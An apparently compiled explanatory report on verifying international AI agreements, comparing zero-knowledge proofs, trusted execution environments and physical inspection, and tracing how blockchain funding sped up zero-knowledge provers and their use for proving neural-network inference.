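# Commercial demand for zero-knowledge proofs and confidential computing, and what it means for funding AI verification

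## What does AI verification need, and who pays for its parts?

AI verification means checking whether claims about the training or use of an AI system are true. A company might want to check a supplier, or a regulator might want to check a company, but the hardest case is one state checking another under an agreement. Such agreements are still proposals, eight of which are compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the party making a claim about its computation, and the verifier is the party checking it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, the prover is a government or a company and the verifier is another government or a third party.

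Suppose country A tells country B that the data centre at a certain address runs only models that both have approved. B could check this if A handed over the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the logs of everything the machines did. A will refuse, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so A would be giving its product to a rival. The logs could also expose users' prompts, training data and methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. The problem is much older than AI. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN inspectors partly because he feared that what they learned about his security apparatus would help foreign powers attack him.

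Even if A handed over weights and logs, B would have no evidence that the machines ran those weights or that the logs were complete. B also has secrets to protect. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) adds that a prover who has read the test can prepare a model to pass it. So B needs evidence that A can't fake, from a process that reveals almost none of either side's secrets.

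### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing anything else about its private inputs. IEEE's *Zero Knowledge Proof* traces the concept to a 1985 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff. Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means the verifier accepts a false claim only with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns only that the claim is true.

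*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) outlines the procedure for a neural network. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then rewrites the model's arithmetic as an enormous set of equations over a finite field, meaning whole numbers that wrap around at some large prime. A wrong value anywhere makes an equation false. The proof system combines the equations into statements about polynomials, and the verifier tests those at random points instead of checking the equations one at a time.

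Random testing works because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. In a field of p elements, a false statement therefore passes one test with probability at most d/p. Some proof systems use fields of about 2^256 elements, which makes that chance effectively zero. Cryptographers measure soundness in bits. At 100 bits, a cheater should expect to need about 2^100 tries.

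All this works only for a claim that is definitely true or false, such as "65537 is a prime number", an example from the US Naval Academy's teaching notes. "This model is safe" is not such a claim. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes the same difficulty with software agents, where the properties people most want to know about, such as the absence of known vulnerabilities, are too open-ended to encode easily in a proof.

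The other difficulty is proving overhead, the work of producing the proof divided by the work of running the computation itself. AI chips are fast because they do approximate arithmetic on numbers with few bits, while producing a proof takes exact arithmetic on numbers with many bits and has to account for every intermediate value. Nearly all the work is in producing the proof rather than checking it, and Xia and colleagues call proving the bottleneck.

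### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or cable, but during processing the data usually sits unprotected in memory, where whoever runs the machine can read it. A TEE blocks access by the operating system, the software that divides a machine among customers, and the hardware's owner. Confidential computing is the commercial use of TEEs to protect data and code during processing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) includes attestation in its definition.

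Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the device and the software it is running. In a typical design, the chip leaves the factory with a private key. At startup, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs that fingerprint with the key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, then compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already read and approved. The signature identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is any good, so it is of little use to a verifier that hasn't read the program.

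This gives A and B a way around their double secrecy problem. In the procedure Baker and colleagues describe, both sides first examine a program's code. Each then encrypts its data and releases it only to that program, running on specific hardware. B's test runs on A's weights inside the chip, which outputs a signed result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a similar exchange.

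Confidential computing requires the verifier to trust the chip's designer, its maker and the way they manage the keys, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. That is awkward if the maker's home country is one of the two parties. With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier relies on cryptographic assumptions instead, so the chip's origin doesn't matter.

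### Inspection methods

Inspection methods rely on physical access or outside measurement, and they differ mainly in what they let the verifier observe.

An inspector visiting a site can see things such as the layout of the building, the number of chips and the cables between them, but not what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues consider this an advantage, since an inspector relying on human senses is very unlikely to leave with a secret. They point out that inspectors worked in much more sensitive places under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But the world has millions of AI chips, and nobody can examine all of them in detail on a rapid schedule.

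*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes network taps, which observe traffic, on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier receives only hashes, which are short fingerprints that don't reveal the data behind them, and the prover keeps the originals. Later the verifier picks some hashes and demands the matching data, which goes to a secure facility for checking and never to the verifier directly. If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k of them at random will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 checks will catch at least one about 96 per cent of the time, however much traffic there was. The taps would miss secret work whose results never leave the building.

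Recomputation means rerunning a sample of the recorded work and comparing the result with what the prover declared. This shows whether the record is accurate, provided that rerunning the work gives the same result. On AI chips it may not, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. Recomputation also requires the model's weights, so it has to happen on machines that both sides trust.

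Power sensors give the verifier the least information. They record how much electricity the chips draw, and from this the verifier estimates how much computing took place and whether the declared work explains it. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for thirty days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 is equivalent to about 417 chips running for the whole period. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips used over several months, so a gap of that size at one site would fall below their threshold. The gaps at twenty such sites could together exceed it if the sites could train one model jointly, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats this kind of distributed training as a serious problem. One benefit of such coarse readings is that they reveal few commercial secrets.

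### Which tool answers which claim

To verify A's claim about its data centre, B must check that the answers leaving the building come from the models A named, that those models have the properties the agreement requires, and that the machines are doing nothing else. If the agreement covers A's whole territory, B must also check for a second, undeclared data centre. Baker and colleagues divide verification in almost exactly this way.

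Different agreements will depend on different parts of verification, and the tools cover some parts better than others. One agreement might require verifying which model answered a question, another how much compute (the total amount of calculation) a training run used, and a third where the chips are.

| Claim | Zero-knowledge proofs | TEEs and attestation | Inspection methods |
|---|---|---|---|
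| This model gave this answer | Yes, at a high proving cost | Yes, given trust in the chip maker | Recomputation of sampled answers |
| This training run used no more than a set amount of compute | Possible for a declared run; still research | Signed activity logs, if the chip has to keep them | Recomputation, with power sensors as a check on the total |
| This data centre ran nothing else | Not alone | Only if no chip can skip the logging | Network taps and power sensors |
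| The chips are here, and there are no others | No | Location only, for chips with the right feature | Site visits, chip registries and supply-chain tracking |

Zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs work best for positive claims, where the prover shows that something happened. The word "only" makes A's claim negative. Harack and colleagues discuss this asymmetry at length, noting that a state can easily demonstrate a capability it has but may struggle to show that it lacks one. A proof that an approved model produced a million answers doesn't show what the machine in the next rack was running.

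TEEs could in principle go further. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which every chip signs a record of all its work and runs only software that enforces the record-keeping. The scheme depends on a security feature that nobody can secretly disable. Commercial customers have little reason to ask for such a feature because they want to protect their own data.

There are high-tech and low-tech ways to verify where chips are. A chip can sign replies to servers around the world, and the reply times show the farthest it could be from each server, as long as nobody has extracted its private key. Or inspectors can count the chips and install cameras. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a possible way to give each chip an identity. Neither approach helps much with undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide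 and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of enforcement to fail as violations require less computing.

### Maturity, and who paid for it

A tool's maturity depends on how much it slows the work down, how soon someone could install it, and what it costs, including any hardware that has to be discarded. It also depends on who has tried to break it, with what resources, and whether anybody runs it on thousands of machines outside a laboratory. A tool can be strong on some of these measures and weak on others, so one that is mature for one buyer may be nowhere near ready for another.

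Confidential computing ships in current NVIDIA data-centre chips, and paying customers use it. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which rates tools by their feasibility for regulators and treaties, puts TEEs on AI chips in the category that still requires research and development. The likeliest reason is that they still need security review, since, as Harack says, nobody designed these mechanisms to withstand attacks by the great powers. Zero-knowledge proofs offer strong guarantees in theory, but generating them takes too much computation for routine use on large models. Site visits have been used in arms control for decades. The taps and sensors are much less developed, and Baker and colleagues still list designing and manufacturing suitable ones, or finding existing products that would work, as open problems.

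Blockchain projects paid for much of the recent engineering of zero-knowledge proofs, because they wanted short proofs that large batches of transactions were correct. Cloud customers and their suppliers paid for confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, lists personal, financial and health data as needing protection. Inspection tools good enough for a treaty have no comparable buyer. Baker and colleagues list research funding among the unmet needs and suggest AI security institutes, philanthropists and the US defence research agency DARPA as sources. FAR.AI's account of the workshop mentions research grants from the organisers and an incubator run by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

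A spillover is a benefit to AI verification from spending that someone made for another purpose. Zero-knowledge proofs and TEEs provide many of them. However, the best-funded tools are those built for other buyers, while the people drafting agreements rely heavily on other tools. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only four include cryptographic proof of training, and four include on-chip verification features. These counts are a rough guide, since they ignore how much weight each proposal puts on a tool and several of the proposals share authors, but commercial funding and the draft agreements clearly emphasise different tools.

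Commercial demand and AI verification overlap on one claim, the identity of the model that gave an answer. FAR.AI describes proving this as tractable with current methods and commercially useful, because developers want to know that nobody has tampered with a deployed model. A bank that sends a question to a model also wants to know which model replied. A rival state worries about what else the data centre is doing, which doesn't matter to the bank.

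How much the lack of a market matters is debatable. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably enough to get verification started, at least for commercial models. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology, so states with enough political will could manage with inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest that a focused effort might produce devices outside the chip within several months. If so, the lack of a market would be fairly easy to make up for.

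On the other side, Baker and colleagues argue that a prover who wants to cheat will do so wherever detection is least likely, so a regime is about as good as its weakest part. If that is right, better proofs of which model answered add little to B's confidence while A can run something else in the next hall. For a claim that includes "only", the weakest part is probably already the one commercial buyers have no reason to fund.

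## How did blockchain money speed up zero-knowledge proofs?

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Thousands of computers, called nodes, each keep a copy, and because their owners don't trust one another, every node reruns every transaction before accepting it. This is very wasteful, which gave people outside universities a reason to want faster proofs.

Suppose running one block (a batch of transactions) takes c units of computation, and the network has N nodes. If every node runs the block, the total is Nc. If one machine instead produces a proof using m times the computation of running the block, and every node checks the proof using v units, the total is mc + Nv. This is less than Nc whenever m is below N(1 − v/c). With 10,000 nodes and a check that takes a tenth as much computation as running the block, a proof saves computation as long as producing it takes less than 9,000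 times as much as running the block.

When an inspectorate checks a rival state's AI, only one or a handful of parties need to verify the computation, so a proof saves no computation and is worth having only because it hides the inputs. Most rollup operators, by contrast, don't need to hide their inputs, since their transactions are public. They pay for proofs that are short and hard to forge.

A rollup executes transactions on its own machines and posts the result to a main chain such as Ethereum. Some rollups post the result without a proof and allow about a week for anyone to challenge it. Others include a proof, and users can withdraw their money once the main chain has checked it. The check costs roughly the same fee however many transactions the proof covers. *你的钱包真的在验证以太坊吗?*, an essay by 马铃薯 for the Chinese-language Ethereum community ETHPanda, explains that operators therefore save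 up transactions until a proof is worth making. At a hypothetical $10 per check, the fee would be ten cents per transaction in a batch of 100 and a tenth of a cent in a batch of 10,000. But larger batches mean longer waits. A cheaper prover lets the operator shorten the wait without raising the price, so operators have a direct reason to pay for one.

The incentive is weaker on Ethereum's main chain. If its nodes checked proofs, thousands of node operators would each save a little, and a few prover operators would bear the cost. That is probably why the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the network, paid for some of the work.

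### Where the money came from

User fees can't have paid for much of this. By 马铃薯's figures, monthly fee income at the two largest rollups fell from a peak of about $11.5 million to $364,000 at Arbitrum One, and from about $20 million in 2024 to $1.9 million at Base. Investors and crypto token holders had far more to spend.

In August 2021 Polygon, which runs networks connected to Ethereum, pledged $1 billion to zero-knowledge technology. It bought the project Hermez for about $250 million and, in December, the start-up Mir for about $400 million, paying in its own tokens. The rollup company StarkWare raised $100 million in May 2022 at a valuation of $8 billion, and Matter Labs, which develops the zkSync rollup, raised $200 million that November.

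Other companies made the prover their product. RISC Zero raised $40 million in July 2023, Succinct announced $55 million in March 2024, and Nexus raised $25 million that June. Among companies designing hardware for proving, Ulvetanna raised $15 million in 2023 and Fabric Cryptography raised $33 million in August 2024. These five rounds total $168 million, but that isn't a measure of research spending, because a venture round also pays for sales staff, lawyers and often a token launch. The price of an acquisition isn't one either, because it goes to the previous owners.

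The Ethereum Foundation paid for work that no single company had much reason to fund. One example is Ethproofs, a public scoreboard launched in January 2025 that shows how quickly and cheaply each team proves Ethereum blocks. By that December, Ethproofs (2025) listed seven zkVMs, 15 provers and about 200,000 verified blocks. Every team on it had released its verifier under open-source licences, so anyone checking AI could reuse that code for free. According to 马铃薯, the Foundation is also using grants to pay four teams to prove one in every ten Ethereum blocks on their own hardware.

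### What the engineers built

To use a proof, developers once had to translate their program by hand into a circuit, the set of equations that the proof covers. Few people could write a circuit, and it had to change whenever the program did. A zkVM needs only one circuit, for a simple processor. A developer writes an ordinary program and compiles it for that processor. The zkVM runs the program and records each step as a row in a table, listing the instruction and the values it read and wrote. The equations then check that each row follows from the one before. This is slower than a good hand-built circuit, but the same prover works for any program, and auditors can concentrate on one piece of software.

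The next gain came from using smaller numbers. Older systems did their arithmetic in fields of about 2^254 elements. A processor has to split such numbers into pieces, so one multiplication takes dozens of smaller ones. Many newer provers use fields of about 2^31 elements, whose numbers fit in a single 32-bit word. But a smaller field weakens soundness. With a polynomial of degree 2^20 and a field of 2^31 elements, the chance d/p that a false statement passes a random test can be as high as 1 in 2,048. Engineers solve this by doing most of the arithmetic in the small field but drawing the random test points from an extension of it with about 2^124 elements, which lowers the maximum chance to about 1 in 2^104.

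Small fields work well with hash-based commitments. The prover evaluates its polynomial at several times as many points as it needs, hashes all the values into a tree, and publishes only the top hash. The verifier picks random positions, and the prover reveals the values there, with enough of the tree to show that it hasn't changed them. A further test shows that the values lie close to a polynomial of low degree. The older alternative, built on elliptic curves, gives much smaller proofs, but its most popular versions require a trusted setup, in which somebody generates secret numbers and promises to destroy them. Two rival states would have trouble agreeing on who should do this, and hash-based commitments don't require it.

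Engineers use recursion to handle long computations. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it has checked other proofs. A zkVM cuts a long run into segments, proves them in parallel on many processors and merges the proofs in pairs. Merging 1,024 segment proofs into one takes ten rounds.

A month after Polygon bought the start-up Mir, Mir's team released Plonky2, which combined a 64-bit field with hash-based commitments and could make a recursive proof in 170 milliseconds on a laptop. Other companies used its open-source successor, Plonky3, in their own zkVMs, including Succinct's SP1.

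The specialised chips have mattered less so far. Ethproofs found that more than 90 per cent of proving clusters used the RTX 5090, a graphics card that NVIDIA sells mainly for video games. Ethproofs rejected data-centre chips such as the H100 as too expensive and too hard to get. The prover companies have therefore also benefited from gamers' demand for graphics cards.

### Proving a block in ten seconds

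In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation engineer Sophia Gold set a target for a zkEVM, a prover for Ethereum's own transactions. According to The Block's *Ethereum devs plan Layer 1 zkEVM rollout* (2025), the zkEVM had to prove 99 per cent of blocks within 10 seconds, on hardware that cost no more than $100,000 and drew less than 10 kW. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a prover that took longer than that would fall behind. Proofs had to be smaller than 300 KiB and offer 128 bits of security, although 100 would be enough at launch. Validators, the nodes that vote on new blocks, would eventually check three independent proofs of each block instead of running its transactions themselves. Gold challenged zkEVM teams to reach the speed target by a conference in November.

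In December, Kadianakis (2025) announced in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that the effort had succeeded. Proving time had dropped from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, costs had fallen 45-fold, and zkVMs could prove 99 per cent of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware.

Ethproofs had published different numbers twelve days earlier in its own review of the year. It reported that latency had fallen fivefold and cost fifteenfold. But in the same review, it reported that the cost per proof had fallen from $1.69 to under a cent, a factor of at least 169.

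These figures can't all measure the same thing. The 16 minutes is probably the time on a single graphics card, because Ethproofs reports that single-card proving fell from 16 minutes to under 60 seconds, a 16-fold gain. Getting down to 16 seconds, a 60-fold gain, probably took more cards as well as better software. The fivefold figure may be an average across all provers, but Ethproofs doesn't define it. Ethproofs admitted that its cost model used stale cloud prices and unverifiable assumptions about the operators, and it planned to measure energy per proof instead.

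By a rough calculation, including hardware makes a proof cost almost ten times as much as counting electricity alone. A $100,000 cluster that proves every block for three years produces about 7.9 million proofs, so the hardware costs about 1.3 cents per proof. Sixteen RTX 5090s running for six seconds at their rated 575 watts use about 0.015 kWh, which costs 0.15 cents at ten cents per kWh. It's fairly safe to conclude that costs fell at least tenfold in 2025 and that proving a block now costs about a cent.

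In May 2026, the company Brevis reported that its Pico Prism 2.0 took an average of 6.1 seconds to prove each block on 16 RTX 5090 cards, over 1,000 consecutive blocks. The previous version took 8.1 seconds on 64 of the same cards, so software improvements cut the card time per block by a factor of 5.3. But these were the company's own tests. 马铃薯 notes that an older version of Pico, running live on Ethproofs, finished only 91.73 per cent of blocks within 12 seconds.

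The Foundation began a more realistic trial in the autumn on Sepolia, a public test network. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds* (2026) describes a setup with 16 RTX 5090 graphics cards running a zkVM called OpenVM. Eight cards work with each of two programs that execute Ethereum blocks, and by late October the setup had produced more than 36,000 proofs. The Foundation's engineer still told validators to keep executing blocks themselves and not to use the proofs when deciding which chain to follow. The July 2025 plan had expected an optional version on the main network within a year.

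### Security came second

Gold's target included 128 bits of security, but many of the provers that met the speed target relied on unproven mathematical conjectures for their advertised security.

The conjectures concern the test of whether committed values lie close to a low-degree polynomial. Suppose the prover evaluates its polynomial at four times as many points as it needs. The proven theorems guarantee, roughly, that each random check catches a cheating prover half the time, which adds one bit of security. Under the strongest conjecture, each check would catch a cheating prover three-quarters of the time, which would add two bits. A team aiming for 100 bits could then use 50 checks instead of 100, and its proofs would be shorter.

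During 2025 researchers disproved some of these conjectures. Kadianakis estimated that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might offer only 80, which would make forging a proof about a million times easier. Forging one would still take a lot of work at 80 bits, and the disproofs don't give anyone a practical attack. But they remove the reason for believing the original number, which is a serious problem for a system that would protect hundreds of billions of dollars.

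The Foundation responded with soundcalc, a tool that estimates each zkVM's security from its parameters and the latest theorems, and with three deadlines.

| Deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | None set | None set | Enter all circuits into soundcalc |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Describe the recursion and sketch why it is sound |
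| End of 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Give a formal argument that the recursion is sound |

There seems to be no public report on whether the teams met the first two. In June 2026, the newest post on the Ethereum Foundation zkEVM team's blog, *Latest Updates & Insights*, was from January. In May, the developers of Pico Prism were still working towards 128 bits of provable security. So it isn't clear that any single prover has met both the speed and security targets, and the cost figures above may not be for proofs that meet the security target.

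A proof system's code can have mistakes even when the theorem behind it is correct. In July 2026 the security firm zkSecurity reported that its AI auditor had found a critical soundness bug in a library for programs that run inside OpenVM. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, explain that many verifiers test whether a product of pairings, an operation on elliptic curves, equals one. The last step of this test raises a number to a very large power, which takes a lot of computation to prove. The library avoided that step by accepting helper values from the prover. One of them, a scaling factor, must come from a restricted set of numbers, but the library didn't check this. A dishonest prover could therefore make any false equation of this kind pass.

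The bug affected only programs that used the library, not OpenVM's proving system, and the developers fixed it in version 1.6.0. Ordinary language models had searched the same code earlier and confidently labelled several findings critical, but none were exploitable. The specialised auditor took more than nine and a half hours, and people then confirmed the result. Chaliasos and Pham argue that two modules can each be secure while their combination isn't, so an auditor that looks at one module at a time will miss the serious bugs.

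Similar flaws kept turning up. In October, EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reported that one of SP1's verifiers didn't check that the dimensions listed in a proof matched the data in it. In November, the rollup Scroll repaired a verifier within a week of a bug-bounty report. The company said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026).

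These discoveries are among the more useful things that blockchain money has bought. Anyone who can forge a proof on a rollup may be able to steal money, so companies pay people to look for flaws first. AI verification would benefit from the repaired code, but forgeries would be harder to notice. Theft from a rollup usually leaves somebody with missing funds, while a forged proof of compliance with a treaty might leave no trace.

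### The BN254 warning

On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254, an elliptic curve that many proof systems use, is no longer secure even against ordinary computers. It urged users of Tornado Cash, a private payment service, to withdraw their funds (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe.

Anyone who breaks the curve can recover the secret numbers from a trusted setup and use them to forge proofs. An attacker could then withdraw other people's deposits from Tornado Cash. According to Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026), an AI-written news summary of the advisory, the Foundation also told rollups and bridges (which move assets between chains) to review their defences if they rely on BN254.

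Many zkVMs are vulnerable at their last step, when they wrap a large hash-based proof in a tiny BN254 proof before posting it. They do this because Ethereum has built-in instructions for checking BN254 proofs cheaply. The inner proof is still sound, but it no longer protects a contract that checks only the wrapper. The Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM target rules out trusted setups and so avoids this kind of wrapper.

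An AI inspectorate would pay no blockchain fees, so it could check the unwrapped proof. But it would then rely on software that gets less commercial use. The SP1 flaw in October affected unwrapped proofs that went straight to SP1's native verifier.

Basis Desk lists the technical details of the BN254 warning as still to come, so it isn't public whether AI had anything to do with it. The warning came during a week of alarm about AI and cryptography. *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps* (Baird, 2026) describes how AI breakthroughs pushed blockchain developers to hurry their plans for replacing vulnerable cryptography. US officials said at the time that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

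The weakness of this family of curves was already known. In 2017 a contributor to the Go programming language, davidlazar (2017), in *x/crypto/bn256*, asked for a warning that a closely related curve provided closer to 96 bits of security than 128. *BN254 security level*, an audit by the security firm Zellic, later put BN254 itself at about 102 bits and noted that the cryptocurrency Zcash had switched curves for this reason. Most Ethereum applications kept using BN254, presumably because its proofs were cheap to check there and nobody had yet lost money because of the weakness.

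The Foundation now seems to be putting safety ahead of speed. In November its researchers recommended Keccak-256 as the hash function for Ethereum's planned move to hash-based cryptography. They chose it over BLAKE3, which is faster to prove, because cryptographers have studied Keccak-256 more thoroughly (Danga, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*). They also passed over Poseidon, a hash designed to take little computation to prove.

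### Would it have happened anyway?

University researchers had most of the ideas first. Joe Kilian described short proofs built from hashes in 1992. The BN254 curve comes from a 2014 paper by Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza, according to a software library's documentation on docs.rs. That paper also showed how to prove that ordinary compiled programs had run correctly on a simple processor, which is what a zkVM does. The same four researchers published a practical form of recursion that year. Public agencies in Israel, Europe and the United States helped pay for this research, and DARPA later ran its own zero-knowledge programme, SIEVE.

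Blockchain money mostly paid for engineering. RISC Zero released a zkVM that ordinary programmers could use eight years after the 2014 paper, and by then rollups had given investors a reason to fund one. The gains of 2025 are stronger evidence that this money sped up proofs, because they followed a public scoreboard and a deadline and came on the exact workload the Foundation had chosen. Better hardware can't explain Pico Prism's improvement.

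Companies have also contributed ideas, not only engineering. Kadianakis names two advances that put the 2026 security targets within reach, WHIR and JaggedPCS. University researchers led the work on WHIR, and a team at Succinct developed JaggedPCS.

Companies outside blockchain contribute too. Google uses zero-knowledge proofs to let people show their age without revealing their identity, and it released the code in July 2025. In October 2026 the Microsoft researcher Srinath Setty presented Magnetar, a proof system for general-purpose computing. *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar* (Potts, 2026) highlights its support for standard programming languages, large speed gains and security against quantum computers. A buyer like Microsoft could matter a great deal for AI verification, because its customers have private data and need proofs that keep it hidden, which most rollups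 don't need.

Magnetar doesn't clearly show what would have happened without blockchains, though. Microsoft researchers were working on practical proofs by 2013, before rollups existed, but Setty also helped design the zkVM Jolt with Justin Thaler of the crypto investment firm a16z crypto. General-purpose provers would probably have arrived without blockchain money, but several years later and with far fewer people trying to break them.

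## How well do blockchain proof tools work on neural networks?

A zkVM can prove any compiled program, so the software that proves Ethereum blocks could also prove a language model's answers, but it would take far too long. The zkVM's table has a row for every instruction the processor runs. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, uses about 17 billion of its weights for every token (a word or part of a word), and each one takes at least one multiplication, so a 1,000-token reply would fill at least 17 trillion rows.

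Developers of proofs for AI have therefore gone back to building circuits by hand, which zkVMs had spared blockchain developers from doing. They still use many of the components that zkVMs are built on. Since 2024, the time needed to prove the output of a language model of a given size has fallen by a factor of about 50, partly because of newer chips.

### Why a transformer is a different workload

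A block of transactions is a collection of small, varied programs that branch, look up balances, check signatures and do all their arithmetic in whole numbers. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, repeats a few operations on very large tables of numbers. Most of its computation is multiplying matrices of weights by activations, the intermediate values that represent the text so far. Between these multiplications, it applies non-linear functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities.

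A hand-built circuit is worthwhile because a neural network's layers repeat the same operations, so one design covers them all. The number format is a bigger problem. Models run on floating-point numbers, which keep a few significant digits and round after each operation, while a proof needs exact arithmetic in a finite field. The usual solution is to build an integer version of the model and prove its computation instead.

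The record of intermediate values is also huge. Solberg (2026) describes Sable, a prover from the company MoonMath.ai. To prove one 16,384-token text on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, Sable has to commit to about 600 billion values. At four bytes each, that is 2.4 terabytes, far more than a graphics card holds. Sable goes through the model one layer at a time and recomputes values it has no room to store.

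### Proving a matrix product with sumcheck

Matrix multiplication takes up most of a model's running time, but it is the easiest part to prove. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. With a protocol called sumcheck, the extra work of proving the result grows only with the number of entries, about 17 million per matrix.

Each entry of the product is a sum. Take the row (2, 3) and the column (5, 7), whose product is 2×5 + 3×7 = 31. The proof that this sum is right goes as follows:

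1. The prover draws a straight line through the row's values at z = 0 and z = 1, which gives 2 + z. The column gives 5 + 2z. Multiplying them gives h(z) = 10 + 9z + 2z².
2. The prover sends h to the verifier, who checks that h(0) + h(1) = 10 + 21 = 31.
3. The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and computes h(10) = 300.
4. The prover opens its commitments to the row and the column at z = 10. They give 12 and 25, and 12 × 25 is indeed 300.

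A prover who claimed 32 would have to send a different polynomial in step 2, such as 10 + 9z + 3z². This polynomial equals 400 at z = 10, so step 4 would fail. Since h has degree 2, a false claim passes with probability at most 2/p in a field of p elements.

Longer rows need more variables, one for each binary digit of an entry's position. Every round fixes one variable at a random value and halves the number of terms left. A row of 4,096 entries takes 12 rounds, and the chance that a false sum passes is at most 24/p, where p is the number of elements in the field the random values come from. For a field of 2^124 elements, that is about 1 in 2^119.

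A single sumcheck covers all 17 million entries of the product matrix. The parties also turn this matrix into a polynomial, and the verifier uses the sumcheck to check its value at one random point. If any entry is wrong, the polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so the check is very likely to catch the error.

*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains how provers link a model's layers. They start with the model's output and work backward. Sumcheck reduces a claim about one layer's output to a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output. The final claims are about the prompt, which the verifier knows, and the weights, which the prover opens against the published commitment.

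### Proving everything else with lookups

Softmax and similar functions are awkward to write as polynomials, so provers use a lookup argument. The parties agree on a table that lists every permitted input with its correct output. For a function with 16-bit inputs, the table has 65,536 rows. The prover then shows that every input-output pair it used appears in the table.

In LogUp, the version that Sable uses, the verifier supplies random multipliers that combine each input-output pair into one number. Call the numbers that the computation used f₁, f₂ and so on, the numbers in the table t₁, t₂ and so on, and the number of times the computation used each table entry m₁, m₂ and so on. The verifier picks a random α, and the prover shows that

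Σ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ).

If the computation used the number 2 twice and 5 once, both sides equal 2/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 5). If the prover adds a 6, which isn't in the table, the left side gains the term 1/(α − 6), and no choice of counts on the right can make the two sides equal except at a few values of α.

The small fields that made blockchain provers fast create a loophole here. Sable's field has p elements, where p is about 2.1 billion, and arithmetic in it wraps around at p. If a prover used the false value 6 exactly p times, the extra term would be p/(α − 6), which equals zero in that field, so the false value would have no effect on the equation. The 16,384-token proof contains about 700 billion lookups, more than enough to repeat a value p times. Sable closes the loophole by splitting the lookups into groups of at most about a billion.

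Sums inside the model can wrap around too. The sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit integers can reach about 2^29, already about a quarter of the 2^31 limit. If a sum could pass the limit, a prover could change the result without making any equation false. Solberg therefore sets bounds for every step and proves that no value within those bounds can wrap.

Matrix products take little computation to prove, so most of the overhead must come from other work. The prover also has to run the integer model, account for the lookups, and encode and hash hundreds of billions of values. Xia and colleagues measured six provers and found that the largest source of overhead depends on the proof system and the length of the text.

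### What carried over from blockchains

Some people who work on blockchain proofs also work on proofs for neural networks. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proves which model produced an output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists as authors Alessandro Chiesa, affiliated with the Swiss university EPFL and the rollup company StarkWare, and Rahul Dalal, affiliated with the zkVM company Succinct and an Anthropic fellowship. Chiesa also co-wrote the 2014 paper on proving ordinary compiled programs.

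Much of the mathematics also carried over. FlashProve uses a 64-bit field called Goldilocks, the same one as Plonky2, and Sable uses KoalaBear, one of the 31-bit fields that blockchain provers adopted for speed. Both systems commit to values with error-correcting codes and hash trees, and neither needs a trusted setup. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that FlashProve's proofs belong to the same family as those of Starknet, StarkWare's network.

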